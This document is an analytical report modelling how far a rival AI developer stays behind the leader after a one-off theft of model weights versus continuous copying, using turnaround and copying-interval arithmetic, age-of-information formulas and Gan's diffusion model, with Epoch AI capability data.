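# How far behind a rival stays after stealing one AI model, and when it copies every model

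## What a rival can copy, and three ways to measure how far behind it is

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and their advantage rests on years of work and billions of dollars. Much of what that money buys is information, including a file of numbers and the know-how that produced it, and someone can copy information without being noticed. A rival company or government that cannot build such a system, or cannot build it as quickly, therefore has a reason to steal one.

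A stolen model moves a rival forward on the day the rival starts running it, but the leader keeps working and may already be training its next model. Whether theft moves the rival forward only once or can keep it close behind the leader for good depends on what the rival takes and how often. It also depends on how "close" is measured, because there are several ways to measure the distance and they can give different answers.

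The leader is whoever has the most capable model, and the follower is a rival behind it. Sometimes two companies share the lead. In November 2026, for example, the newsletter writer Zvi put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a broad index of AI capability in *AI #195*.

### Weights, insights and outputs

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, which is expensive. After training, the model is stored as a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes what a thief gets as immediate capability. The thief can run the model, fine-tune it (train it a little further for the thief's own purposes) and profit from it without doing any research. The capability is not quite immediate, because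 the thief still has to get the file out and make it work on its own machines. The file may also reveal some of the techniques behind the model, but it does not include the leader's next model.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Some insights concern training itself, such as a better way of cleaning data or the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Others improve a model after its main training. The best known of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer further training. A third kind makes a finished model cheaper to run. A rival that steals an insight doesn't get a working model, but it can use the insight to improve each new generation of its own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a rival that learned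 of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it, and could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

However, the thief would also have needed chips, data and engineers to train them, and a stolen recipe is worth little without these. The same report cites two growth rates. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year. Over a similar period, the computing power that developers used to train their largest models grew about fivefold a year. A rival that stole every technique but bought no chips would get only the threefold gain. That figure is an average over many techniques, so it does not give the value of any single stolen idea. Some ideas keep their value for years, others for only a few weeks before somebody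 else finds them.

Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty specialists in AI and security, who rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. These ratings are expert judgment, not a count of thefts, but they suggest that a rival might keep stealing insights even if it could not steal weights again.

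A rival can also copy a model without breaking in. Once a developer lets customers use a model, they can collect its answers in bulk and train another model on them. Researchers call this distillation, and it doesn't require access to the original model's weights. The new model imitates some of the original's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, so the use of distillation doesn't prove that anyone has copied a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list it among the methods that helped the Chinese company DeepSeek compete with leading American models on several tests while using far less computing power.

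A rival can distil a model only after the leader offers it to the public or to some customers. A thief inside the leader's network can take it earlier, which can put the thief a whole model ahead of the distiller. Zvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic already had a later model in internal use when it released Claude Mythos 5.2, but judges the two reasonably close in capability.

### One theft, or lasting access

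In a one-off theft, a rival copies the leader's newest model once and keeps it, but gets no later access because the leader repairs the weakness or dismisses the insider. In continuous copying, the rival has lasting access and can take each new model, or each new insight, as it appears. An intruder who stayed in the leader's network unnoticed for years could do this, and so could a government that was paying one of the leader's well-placed employees.

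Even a rival that copies continuously gets each model later than the leader, because it has to find out that the model exists, take the file, check that the copy is genuine and complete, and get it running. The turnaround time, *d*, is the number of months from when a model exists at the leader to when the rival has a copy in use. The copying interval, *D*, is the number of months between one copy and the next. These can vary separately, so two rivals with lasting access can be in quite different positions. One might need only two weeks to put a stolen file to work but manage just one theft a year, while another might copy every model but need half a year to get each one running.

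Diffusion is any flow of the leader's knowledge to the follower, whether by publication, hiring, imitation or theft. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development between two rival powers, treats diffusion as a single flow that closes a fixed share of the remaining distance each month. This simplifies the mathematics but treats theft and publication alike. A leader that prevents theft can still lose some of its lead through publication. A stolen model also arrives all at once, while knowledge from publications and new employees arrives gradually.

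### Gap, lag and catch-up time

Gan separates three quantities that people easily run together when they speak of a rival being "behind":

- The **capability gap** is the difference in capability between leader and follower at one moment.
- The **calendar lag** is the time since the leader was at the follower's present capability.
- The **catch-up time** is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped.

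The gap can be measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The index combines the results of 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. Epoch works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models that have taken several, and it gives higher scores to models that do better on the harder ones. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. A score is abstract on its own, as Epoch AI concedes, and has meaning only through the test results that go with it.

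Frontier pace is how fast the leader's capability advances. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then, according to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, the best score has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. The frontier therefore now advances by a little under 1.2 points a month.

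A follower's gap in points depends on how fast the frontier is moving, as well as on its lag in time. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier moved at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A follower that was always exactly two months behind would have been 1.3 points short of the leader in the slower period and 2.5 points short in the faster one. Its gap would have nearly doubled even though its lag stayed the same.

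The score gap and the calendar lag can both be read from the same table. When xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, it scored 153.9. The best model on Epoch's list at that date, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, so the gap was 8.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to pass Grok's score, in December 2025, so the calendar lag was seven months.

Neither number is very precise. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range that equals five and a half months of progress at the present pace. The index is precise enough to distinguish a lag of a year from a lag of a month, but distinguishing one month from two would be hard, and that difference matters if a rival is copying quickly. The index also dates models by their release, so it misses whatever the leader is running in private. The estimated lag also depends on the measure used. DeepSeek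 put its own V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's newsletter issue *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026), while Epoch's scores imply a lag of more than eight months.

Catch-up time can't be read from a table of scores, because it is the time a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. In Gan's illustrative case, a follower six months behind needs twelve months. Much of its speed comes from what it learns from the leader, and as it draws closer there is less left to learn, until only its own slower research carries it forward. With the leader's computing power, the same follower would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan takes the six and the twelve from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations, not as estimates for any real country. Whatever the exact figures, a calendar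 lag alone does not show how strong a follower would be on its own.

This measure gives an odd result for a rival that relies on copying weights. If the leader stopped, the rival would copy the last model and catch up one turnaround time later, however weak its own research was. After that it would have nothing left to copy, and could advance only as fast as its own research allowed.

### When AI does the research

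AI progress may speed up, because AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. Automating AI research means having AI models write the code, run the experiments and eventually decide what to try next, in place of human researchers. Each better model then speeds up the development of the next one.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3, as Zvi reported. This speedup does not translate directly into index points, because computing power and the time that experiments take also limit how quickly a better model appears.

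The acceleration is much stronger in Gan's model, which covers the stretch from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the distance and three for the second. These figures are again assumptions of a scenario, but they show how a fixed lag in time can become a growing gap in capability. Gan's equations imply that a rival exactly two months behind would trail by less than 3 percent of the whole distance at the beginning and by about 40 percent when the leader finishes.

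## The arithmetic of one theft and of repeated theft

A short calculation, made for this report, shows why one theft and lasting access lead to such different results. It uses round numbers and leaves out many factors, including how the leader might respond.

The arithmetic counts progress in months. One month of progress is whatever the leader achieves in a month, however much that adds to its score on a capability index. The rival does its own research and runs *L* months behind, so in month *t* it is where the leader was in month *t* − *L*. That distance stays the same as long as nobody steals anything.

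Eight months is a defensible value for *L*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about equal to models only two months old. However, CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and some of those tests are not public, so its estimate is probably more reliable.

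### One theft

Suppose the rival steals the leader's newest model in month 0 and has it in use in month *d*. The leader has moved on by *d* months in the meantime, so the rival's lag drops from *L* to *d*. After that the stolen model stays as it is while the leader keeps advancing, and the lag grows by one month every month. The rival's own research has continued in the background, and in month *L* it produces a model as good as the stolen one. From then on the rival is back where it would have been without the theft. So from month *d*:

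lag = the smaller of *t* and *L*

With *L* = 8 and *d* = 2, the rival is still eight months behind in month 1. It is two months behind in month 2, five in month 5, and eight again in month 8. The advantage lasts *L* − *d* = 6 months.

The theft cuts the rival's lag by six months at first, and this saving shrinks to zero over the next six months. The saving averages three months, so adding up the lag saved in each month gives a total of 18. The general formula is (*L* − *d*)²/2. The difference is squared because a slower turnaround both reduces the initial saving and shortens the time it lasts. If the rival needed four months to get the model running, the total would fall from 18 to 8. If it needed eight months, it would gain nothing.

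The result is just as sensitive to *L*, which varies. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the lag has been as short as four months and as long as 14. With a two-month turnaround, a theft would give an advantage of two months at the shortest lag and 12 at the longest. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a collection of brief forum posts, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would sell for much, for a similar reason. If models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind the best ones, a buyer has little reason to pay for the difference.

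However, these lags compare released models, and a thief inside the leader's network can take an unreleased one. If the leader uses its models privately for three months before releasing them, a rival eight months behind the public frontier is eleven months behind the private one. A theft with the same turnaround then gains the rival nine months instead of six. Banerjee also thinks an unreleased model is the more valuable target, mainly because the thief could use it to speed up its own research.

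### Building on the stolen model

So far the rival has only run the stolen model. It could also treat the model as a new starting point and improve it. Let *r* be the pace of that work as a share of the frontier pace, so that *r* = 0.5 means half a month of progress per month. By month *t* the rival has worked on the model for *t* − *d* months and has gained *r*(*t* − *d*) months of progress. Until the lag is back at *L*:

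lag = *t* − *r*(*t* − *d*)

The lag now grows by 1 − *r* each month instead of by one, and the advantage lasts (*L* − *d*)/(1 − *r*) months. With *L* = 8 and *d* = 2, the results are:

| *r* | Lag in month 12 | How long the advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 0.25 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 4.5 months | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 3 months | 5 years |
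| 1 | 2 months | permanent |

The claim that a single theft gives only a temporary gain therefore depends on *r*. It holds well if *r* is below a half. At 0.9 the gain is only technically temporary, since five years is a very long time in this industry. If *r* is above 1, the rival overtakes the leader. At *r* = 1.2, it would draw level ten months after it began to use the model.

The value of *r* can be far below 1 even for a rival that keeps up with the leader's pace while eight months behind. Part of that pace comes from learning from the leader, and a stolen model that brings the rival close to the frontier takes most of that help away. In Gan's model, a follower with the same capability as the leader does its own research at about 13 percent of the leader's full pace. With *r* = 0.13, the advantage lasts 6.9 months, hardly longer than if the rival had only run the stolen model. Gan derived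 the 13 percent figure from a scenario, so it is not an estimate for an actual company or country.

The stolen model might itself raise *r* by doing research for the thief. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times as fast, which a thief could use in its own laboratory. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, the Chinese company DeepCent rushes to get a stolen model running for this purpose. The model had tripled the pace at which its American developer, OpenBrain, found better algorithms.

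The speedup helps the rival catch up less than it might seem to, because the leader gets the same help from the same model. *r* is the rival's pace as a share of the leader's, so a fivefold speedup for both leaves it unchanged. Gan's 13 percent already assumes that both sides have equally capable AI. The theft removes the disadvantage of a weaker AI assistant, but a rival with fewer chips or less experienced researchers is still slower. One theft would bring *r* near 1 only if the rival already nearly matched the leader in everything except the model.

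### A copy every few months

With continuous copying the rival doesn't have to keep up by its own efforts. Suppose it takes a copy every *D* months and has each one in use *d* months after the model came into existence. The lag is *d* when a copy goes into use. It then grows by a month each month until the next copy replaces it, so it moves between *d* and *d* + *D*. It climbs evenly, so its mean is halfway:

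mean lag = *d* + *D*/2

With *d* = 2 and *D* = 3, the lag moves between two and five months and averages 3.5. The range would be the same in the tenth year as in the first, because neither limit depends on *t*.

*Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys the mathematics of communication networks in which a receiver gets status updates from a distant source, such as a sensor in a car. The "age" of the receiver's information is the time since the source created the newest update that has arrived. It grows steadily until a fresher update arrives, then drops, so its graph looks like the teeth of a saw. A rival's calendar lag follows the same graph, with stolen models in place of updates.

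Their general formula covers intervals of different lengths. For a constant turnaround, the mean lag is *d* plus the average of the squared intervals divided by twice the average interval. Irregular copying leaves the rival further behind on average than regular copying of the same number of models, because the rival spends most of its time in the long intervals, when its copy gets old. If the intervals alternate between one month and five, the average interval is still three months, but the mean lag rises from 3.5 months to about 4.2.

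A rival could also copy too often. Yates and colleagues point out that sending updates as fast as possible may leave the receiver with older information, because the updates pile up in a queue. A rival with a single team that needs two months per model would have this problem if it stole one every month and worked through them all. It would do better to skip some and always start on the newest. Its lag would then range from two to four months and average three.

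Over time, continuous copying helps a rival far more than one theft. It lowers the average lag from eight months to 3.5, which keeps the rival 4.5 months closer for as long as the copying continues. Added up month by month, four months of copying reduce the lag by as much as the single theft did in total. Each copy is worth less than the single theft, though, because it replaces an earlier copy that was still useful.

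The rival's own skill also matters less under repeated theft. If the rival improves each copy at a fraction *r* of the frontier pace, its mean lag is *d* + (1 − *r*)*D*/2. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the mean lag only from 3.5 months to 2.75, whereas after a single theft the same change doubles the length of the advantage.

All this assumes that copies arrive often enough. If more than *L* − *d* months pass between them, the rival falls back to its own line each time, as it would after a single theft. Suppose one rival needs only two weeks to put a stolen file to work but steals just one a year. Its lag grows from half a month to eight months, stays there for four and a half months until the next copy, and averages 5.7 months over the year. Suppose another rival copies every model but needs half a year to get each one running. If a new model appears every month and a half, this rival's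 lag moves between 6 and 7.5 months and averages about 6.8. The first rival is closer to the leader on average, though it has no advantage from theft for more than a third of the year.

### Attempts that fail

Some attempts will fail. Suppose the rival tries every *D* months and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. On average it needs 1/*p* attempts per success. *D* in the formula above gives way to a random interval: *D* if the first attempt works, 2*D* if the second does, and so on. *Optimal Sampling for Data Freshness* (2022), a study of unreliable data links, uses the same assumption: the age falls to the transmission delay at each success and keeps growing through the failures. With these intervals the general formula becomes:

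mean lag = *d* + *D*(1/*p* − 1/2)

If every attempt succeeds, *p* is 1 and the mean lag is *d* + *D*/2, as before. If half of them succeed, the mean lag for *d* = 2 and *D* = 3 rises from 3.5 months to 6.5. It would be only five months if the same number of successful copies came at regular six-month intervals. The other month and a half arises because the rival sometimes fails two or three times in a row and is left with a very old model.

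The formula overstates the lag here because it lets the lag grow without limit. The rival's own research keeps it from ever falling more than eight months behind. With that limit, the mean lag is about 5.4 months, and the rival is back to the level of its own research for a quarter of the time. The formula is accurate only while the mean lag stays well below *L*.

Protecting a model for a short period is also different from protecting every model for years. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* rates developers by whether they could robustly stop a given class of attacker from stealing model weights in under two months. If a developer would stop nine out of ten such attempts, an attacker who tried six times a year would still have a 47 percent chance of getting at least one model within the year. But these thefts would be too rare for continuous copying, and the attacker's average lag, with the limit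 of eight months, would fall only to about 7.1 months.

The assumption that attempts are independent fits a radio link better than it fits theft. Interference doesn't get worse because the last message got through, but a company that discovers a theft will look for how the thief got in. In *AI 2027* the leader notices the theft as it happens, and the White House sends military and intelligence staff to prevent another, so *p* would fall sharply after the first success. If the theft went undetected, *p* might rise instead, because the thief would know the company's systems better by the second attempt.

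### Models that arrive in steps

In all these calculations the leader advances smoothly, but in practice developers tend to finish one model and use it until the next is ready. If a new model arrives every *D* months and the rival copies each one, the leader is ahead for *d* months after each arrival. If *d* is shorter than *D*, the rival then has the leader's best model too, and the two are level for the remaining *D* − *d* months.

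With *d* = 2 and *D* = 3, the rival is one model behind for two months out of three and level in the third, whereas it is never level if models improve smoothly. The gap averages two months' worth of progress, against 3.5 in the smooth case. It is smaller because the leader can't yet use the model it is still training.

Epoch AI's list has eight intervals between record-setting models from June 2025 to June 2026. They ranged from 23 to 61 days and averaged about a month and a half. A rival with a two-month turnaround would never have drawn level, because a better model always came out first. With a one-month turnaround, it would have been level for a little over a third of the year. These dates are for public releases by three companies, so the rival would have needed access to all three, and the companies had the models before they released them. But the comparison shows that the time a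 rival spends level depends heavily on the length of *d* relative to *D*.

The steps may also get smaller. *AI 2027* describes a leading company, OpenBrain, that trains its model continuously and updates the weights every day. A stolen copy is out of date within a day, so the smooth calculation applies again.

### What happens when the leader speeds up

None of the formulas for continuous copying includes the frontier pace. If the leader began progressing twice as fast, a rival with *d* = 2 and *D* = 3 would still be 3.5 months behind on average, but its capability gap would double from 4.1 index points to 8.2.

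A rival that relies on its own research would fare worse. Suppose the leader's pace doubles from 14 points a year to 28, while the rival's own research continues at 14. The rival would be ten months behind after one year, instead of eight, and sixteen months behind after two. Copying becomes more valuable to the rival as the leader accelerates, because the lag grows if the rival relies on its own research but not if it copies.

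This holds only if *d* and *D* stay the same. A faster leader might produce new models more often, so a rival with good access could copy more often and its lag would shorten. If *D* fell from three months to one and a half, the mean lag would fall to 2.75 months. The new models might also be larger and take longer to steal and run, which would lengthen the lag.

Converting months into points is reliable only on average. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models since January 2026 have been four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag would be only 4.7 points.

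The harm from being behind need not be proportional to the lag either. Yates and colleagues allow for this with a function that assigns a penalty to each age of information. In one of their examples the penalty grows exponentially, so that it is about eight times as large at age eight as at age two, instead of four times. If a rival's losses grew this way, its worst months would matter more than the mean lag suggests, and irregular copying would be an even poorer substitute for regular copying.

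### Assumptions to test

The largest uncertainty is whether the thefts happen at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so a high *p* is conceivable for a major state. But there is no public case of stolen weights from which to estimate *p*, *D* or *d*. Of the quantities in the model, only *L* and the frontier pace come from measurements of real AI systems.

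The calculation assumes that the turnaround time *d* is constant and that a copy works as well for the thief as for the leader. It leaves out the chips needed to run the model, which the rival would have to take from its own research. If *d* were closer to eight months than to two, even perfect access would gain the rival very little.

It also assumes that the rival's own models stay the same distance, *L*, behind the leader's. *L* can change quickly. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was a little over four months behind the frontier in July 2026, about half the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The rival's own models keep pace partly because knowledge flows from the leader by ordinary means. If theft replaced some of the rival's own work, *L* could grow while the rival was copying, and the rival would be further behind than before if it lost access.

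The value of *r* is also uncertain, and the argument that one theft gives a temporary gain depends on it. Stealing insights could raise *r*, although stealing weights does not.

Finally, this calculation leaves out the leader's reactions. The leader could tighten its security after a theft, hold back a model or slow its research to protect its secrets, and each of these would change *p*, *D* or the frontier pace.

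## Models in which the follower also learns from the leader

The calculation for a single theft treated the rival's own lag as fixed, although the lag stays steady partly because the rival learns from the leader. Gan's model of November 2026 includes this learning, so an equation gives the speed at which the effect of a theft wears off. The simpler calculation relied on an assumed number, *r*, instead.

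### Own research plus a share of the gap

In Gan's equation the follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's pace = *a* + *δG*

The first term, *a*, is the progress the follower would make from its own research alone. The second is diffusion, where *G* is the capability gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. With a gap of 10 units and a *δ* of 0.1, the follower would gain one unit a month from the leader's knowledge, on top of *a*.

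The leader advances at the frontier pace, *ν*, which widens the gap, while the follower's progress narrows it:

monthly change in *G* = *ν* − *a* − *δG*

When the gap is wide, the follower learns a lot and the gap shrinks. When it is narrow, there is little left to learn and the gap grows. It settles where the change is zero:

stationary gap = (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*

If the leader advances faster than the follower's own research, learning therefore never closes the gap completely and only determines how far behind the follower settles. If the leader slows to less than *a*, the formula turns negative, and the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

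To get the catch-up time, suppose the leader stops, so that *ν* is zero. The gap then shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month. The easiest way to solve this is to add *a*/*δ* to the gap. The sum decays at the constant rate *δ*, from *G* + *a*/*δ* when the leader stops to *a*/*δ* when the follower draws level. The time this takes is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two values, divided by the rate:

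catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*

If capability is measured in months of the leader's progress, *ν* is 1 and the gap equals the calendar lag. If, for example, *a* is about 0.2 and *δ* about 0.133, the stationary gap is six months. At that gap the follower keeps pace with the leader, but only a fifth of its progress is its own work, and the rest comes from diffusion. If the leader stopped, the catch-up time would be 12 months, rather than the six it would take at constant speed, because diffusion shrinks with the gap. The follower would close the first half of the gap in a little under four months and need more than eight for the second.

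This version assumes constant speeds. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better AI. With the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

### Where the six and the twelve come from

Nobody has measured the 81 percent. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time as targets and worked out which values of *a* and *δ* would produce them. Both targets come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of August 2026 proposals for American regulation. It estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gives no derivation for either figure.

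The result depends heavily on which end of that range is right. With constant speeds and a catch-up time of 12 months, a four-month lead implies that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent. The 81 percent also isn't independent evidence that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It is calculated from the one-year catch-up time, and the AI Futures Project expects the catch-up to take a year because it already believes this about China's progress.

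Most of Gan's other inputs are assumptions too: that computing power doubles every six months, that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace, and that the most capable AI in the model makes research ten times as fast as the least capable does.

The model is more useful for comparing cases. Gan puts the follower six months behind in every case and varies how much of its initial progress comes from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up when diffusion supplies 81 percent of that progress, 9.1 months at 61 percent, 7.6 months at 41 percent, and 6.0 months with no diffusion. Two rivals with the same score on every benchmark can therefore differ by a factor of two in how long they would take to catch up.

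Halving *δ* lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The effect is modest because the follower closes the last part of the gap mainly through its own research. Cutting the speed of that research by 25 percent lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months. When speeds are constant, small percentage cuts in *δ* and in the follower's research speed are equally effective, with a 10 percent cut in either adding about 0.6 months.

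However, the 14.9 months apply to a follower that is six months behind when its access to the leader's knowledge gets worse. If *δ* stayed at half its value while the leader kept advancing, the follower would gradually fall further behind. In the constant-speed version, its stationary gap would double from six months to 12. A lasting change in diffusion therefore affects the follower's long-run gap much more than how fast it catches up from a given position.

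### A single theft as a shock

Gan does not model theft. This report applies the constant-speed version of Gan's equation to theft by treating a stolen model as a sudden cut in *G*. The theft does not change the equation, so the gap then starts moving back to its stationary value.

Suppose a theft cuts the gap from six months to two. After *t* months:

*G* = 6 − 4*e*^(−0.133*t*)

The gap is 4.2 months half a year after the theft, 5.2 months after a year and 5.8 months after two years. Half of the follower's remaining advantage from the theft disappears every 5.2 months. The benefit of a one-off theft is still temporary, but it no longer has a clear end date, as it did in the simpler arithmetic.

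The effect also lasts longer. A rival that only ran the stolen model would be six months behind again after four months. Adding up the lag saved in each month gives a total of 8 for that rival and about 30 for the follower in the equation. The totals differ because the equation treats all capability alike, so a follower that cuts its gap to two months by theft does research as if it had closed the gap by itself. This is doubtful for model weights, which don't include the data, code or experience that produced them. The real effect probably lies between the two cases, and closer to the shorter one if the thief knows little about how the leader built the model.

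The equation also replaces the fixed *r* of the earlier arithmetic with a number that changes with the gap. Right after the theft, the follower's pace is 0.2 + 0.133 × 2, or a little under half the leader's. As the gap widens, the follower has more to learn from the leader, and its pace rises back towards the leader's.

How long the benefit lasts depends on how much the follower relied on diffusion before the theft. The table compares three followers that are six months behind before the theft and two months behind after it.

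| Months since the theft | Only runs the stolen model | Builds on it, 80% of progress from diffusion | Builds on it, 40% of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 24 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

A rival with stronger research of its own keeps more of the benefit of the theft. In the extreme case, a follower that learned nothing from the leader but still advanced at the same rate would stay two months behind permanently.

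For the follower that depends on diffusion for 80 percent of its progress, the theft cuts the lag by two thirds but the catch-up time by only about half, because stealing a model doesn't improve the follower's own research. At a gap of two months, this follower would still need 6.3 months to draw level with a leader that stopped making progress.

### Lasting access moves the resting point

The equation can represent continuous copying in two ways, depending on what the rival steals. A rival that steals model weights improves suddenly with each theft, so its gap drops to the same low value each time. If a theft every three months cuts the gap to two months, the gap ranges from 2.0 to 3.3 months and averages 2.7. That is close to the 2.75 months that the simpler arithmetic gave for a rival that improved each copy at half the leader's pace. With one theft a year, the gap grows to 5.2 months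 before each theft and averages four.

A steady flow of insights is more like a lasting rise in *δ*. *δ* would have to triple, from 13.3 to 40 percent of the gap each month, to hold the gap at two months. Two months would then be the new stationary value, and the gap would stay there without any further shock. If the rival later lost its access, *δ* would fall back and the gap would return to six months along the same curve as after a single theft.

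If the leader stops, a rival that copies weights catches up one turnaround time later, which is two months in this example. A rival with a tripled *δ* needs four months, because it gets fewer insights from the leader as the gap closes and has to finish the work itself.

Both versions assume that the follower learns from the leader's actual frontier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competition between AI firms, instead assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others only after a deployment lag. It finds that a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

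Gan's diffusion term has no such delay, but one is easy to add. If the follower can learn only from models that are at least three months old, its stationary gap grows from six months to nine. The follower would then gain more by stealing a model from inside the leader's network. But if the theft brought it within two months of the private frontier, it would be ahead of everything the leader had published. It would have only its own research for about the first five weeks, until it fell three months behind again and could learn from public sources.

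### A leader that speeds up

In the simpler arithmetic, a rival that relied on its own research fell ever further behind once the leader doubled its pace. With diffusion, the gap levels off. If *ν* doubles and *a* and *δ* stay the same, the stationary gap grows from 6 to 13.5 months of progress at the old pace. At its doubled pace, the leader covers that distance in 6.8 months, so the calendar lag hardly changes.

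The lag settles below 1/*δ*, which is 7.5 months here, however fast the leader becomes, because a faster leader produces more new knowledge to pass on and the transfer grows with it. Lasting access with a *δ* of 40 percent would lower the ceiling to 2.5 months. Copying still helps a great deal, but a rival can keep its lag from growing without stealing anything, as long as diffusion closes a fixed share of any gap, however wide.

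Economists have disagreed about that assumption for decades, in the context of poor countries learning from rich ones. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed an equation of almost the same form as Gan's. In the notation of Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, the productivity of a follower country grows at the rate

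*g* + *c*(*A*ₘ/*A* − 1)

where *A* is the follower's productivity, *A*ₘ the leader's, *g* the growth from the follower's own innovation and *c* the speed of diffusion. Multiplying by *A* turns the second term into *c*(*A*ₘ − *A*), a fixed share of the gap. Both *g* and *c* rise with education, because people have to understand a technology before they can adopt it.

In this model, every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader, at a fixed fraction of the leader's productivity. That fraction is *c*/(*c* − *g* + *g*ₘ), where *g*ₘ is the leader's growth rate. If the leader grows at 2 percent a year, the follower's own innovation adds 1 percent (*g*), and *c* is 3 percent, the follower settles at 75 percent of the leader's level. If the leader grew at 5 percent instead, the follower would also grow at 5 percent but would settle at 43 percent of the leader's level.

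The alternative is logistic diffusion, in which the second term is *c*(1 − *A*/*A*ₘ). The two versions are nearly identical when the follower is close to the leader, but the logistic term can't exceed *c* however far behind the follower is. This limit may reflect that a distant technology is too different from anything the follower can use. In the example, diffusion adds at most 3 percentage points to the follower's growth, which therefore can't exceed 4 percent. If the leader grows at 2 percent, the follower settles at two thirds of the leader's level. If the leader grows at 5 percent, the follower's level relative to the leader's declines towards zero.

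Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the data favoured the logistic one. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up in productivity growth with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. They acknowledge that this was not a formal test of the model. By 1995 only four countries were still below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years.

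A Chinese AI company is better placed to learn from the leader than Mali or Nepal was in 1960, because its engineers can read any paper that an American laboratory publishes. The logistic result is still a reason to doubt that *δ* would stay constant if the leader became several times faster. The follower might lack the chips to try out what it learned, or the newest techniques might work only with an AI that it didn't yet have. Stealing a working model would then help the follower more than in the constant-*δ* calculation, because it would bring the follower close enough to learn from the leader again.

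### Copying costs something and changes what the follower does

In Nelson and Phelps's model, knowledge flows to the follower for free, which leaves unexplained why anyone would pay for research when they could wait and copy. Benhabib and Spiegel survey later models that address this by giving imitation a cost. In Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's model, rich countries innovate under patent protection, while poorer countries, where labour is cheaper, pay to imitate. In a model by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, innovation is cheap relative to imitation for the leader, and the reverse is true for the follower. In Jan Eeckhout and Boyan Jovanovic's model, imitators can use a technology only after a delay, which is enough to make staying ahead worthwhile for innovators. This delay plays much the same role as the turnaround time for a stolen model.

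These models also suggest that *a* and *δ* are not independent. In one extension that Benhabib and Spiegel sketch, a country with a fixed number of researchers assigns them all to imitation while it is far behind, and all to innovation once it is close enough. A rival with a good source inside the leader's network might similarly let its own research decline.

While the copying lasts, this would widen the rival's gap only slightly. With *δ* at 40 percent, the gap would rise from 2 months to 2.5 if the rival stopped its own research completely. But if it lost access before rebuilding its research, the gap would grow toward 7.5 months, which is more than before the first theft. The rival would also never quite catch up with a leader that stopped advancing, since only the rival's own research closes the last of the gap.

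### Insights without chips

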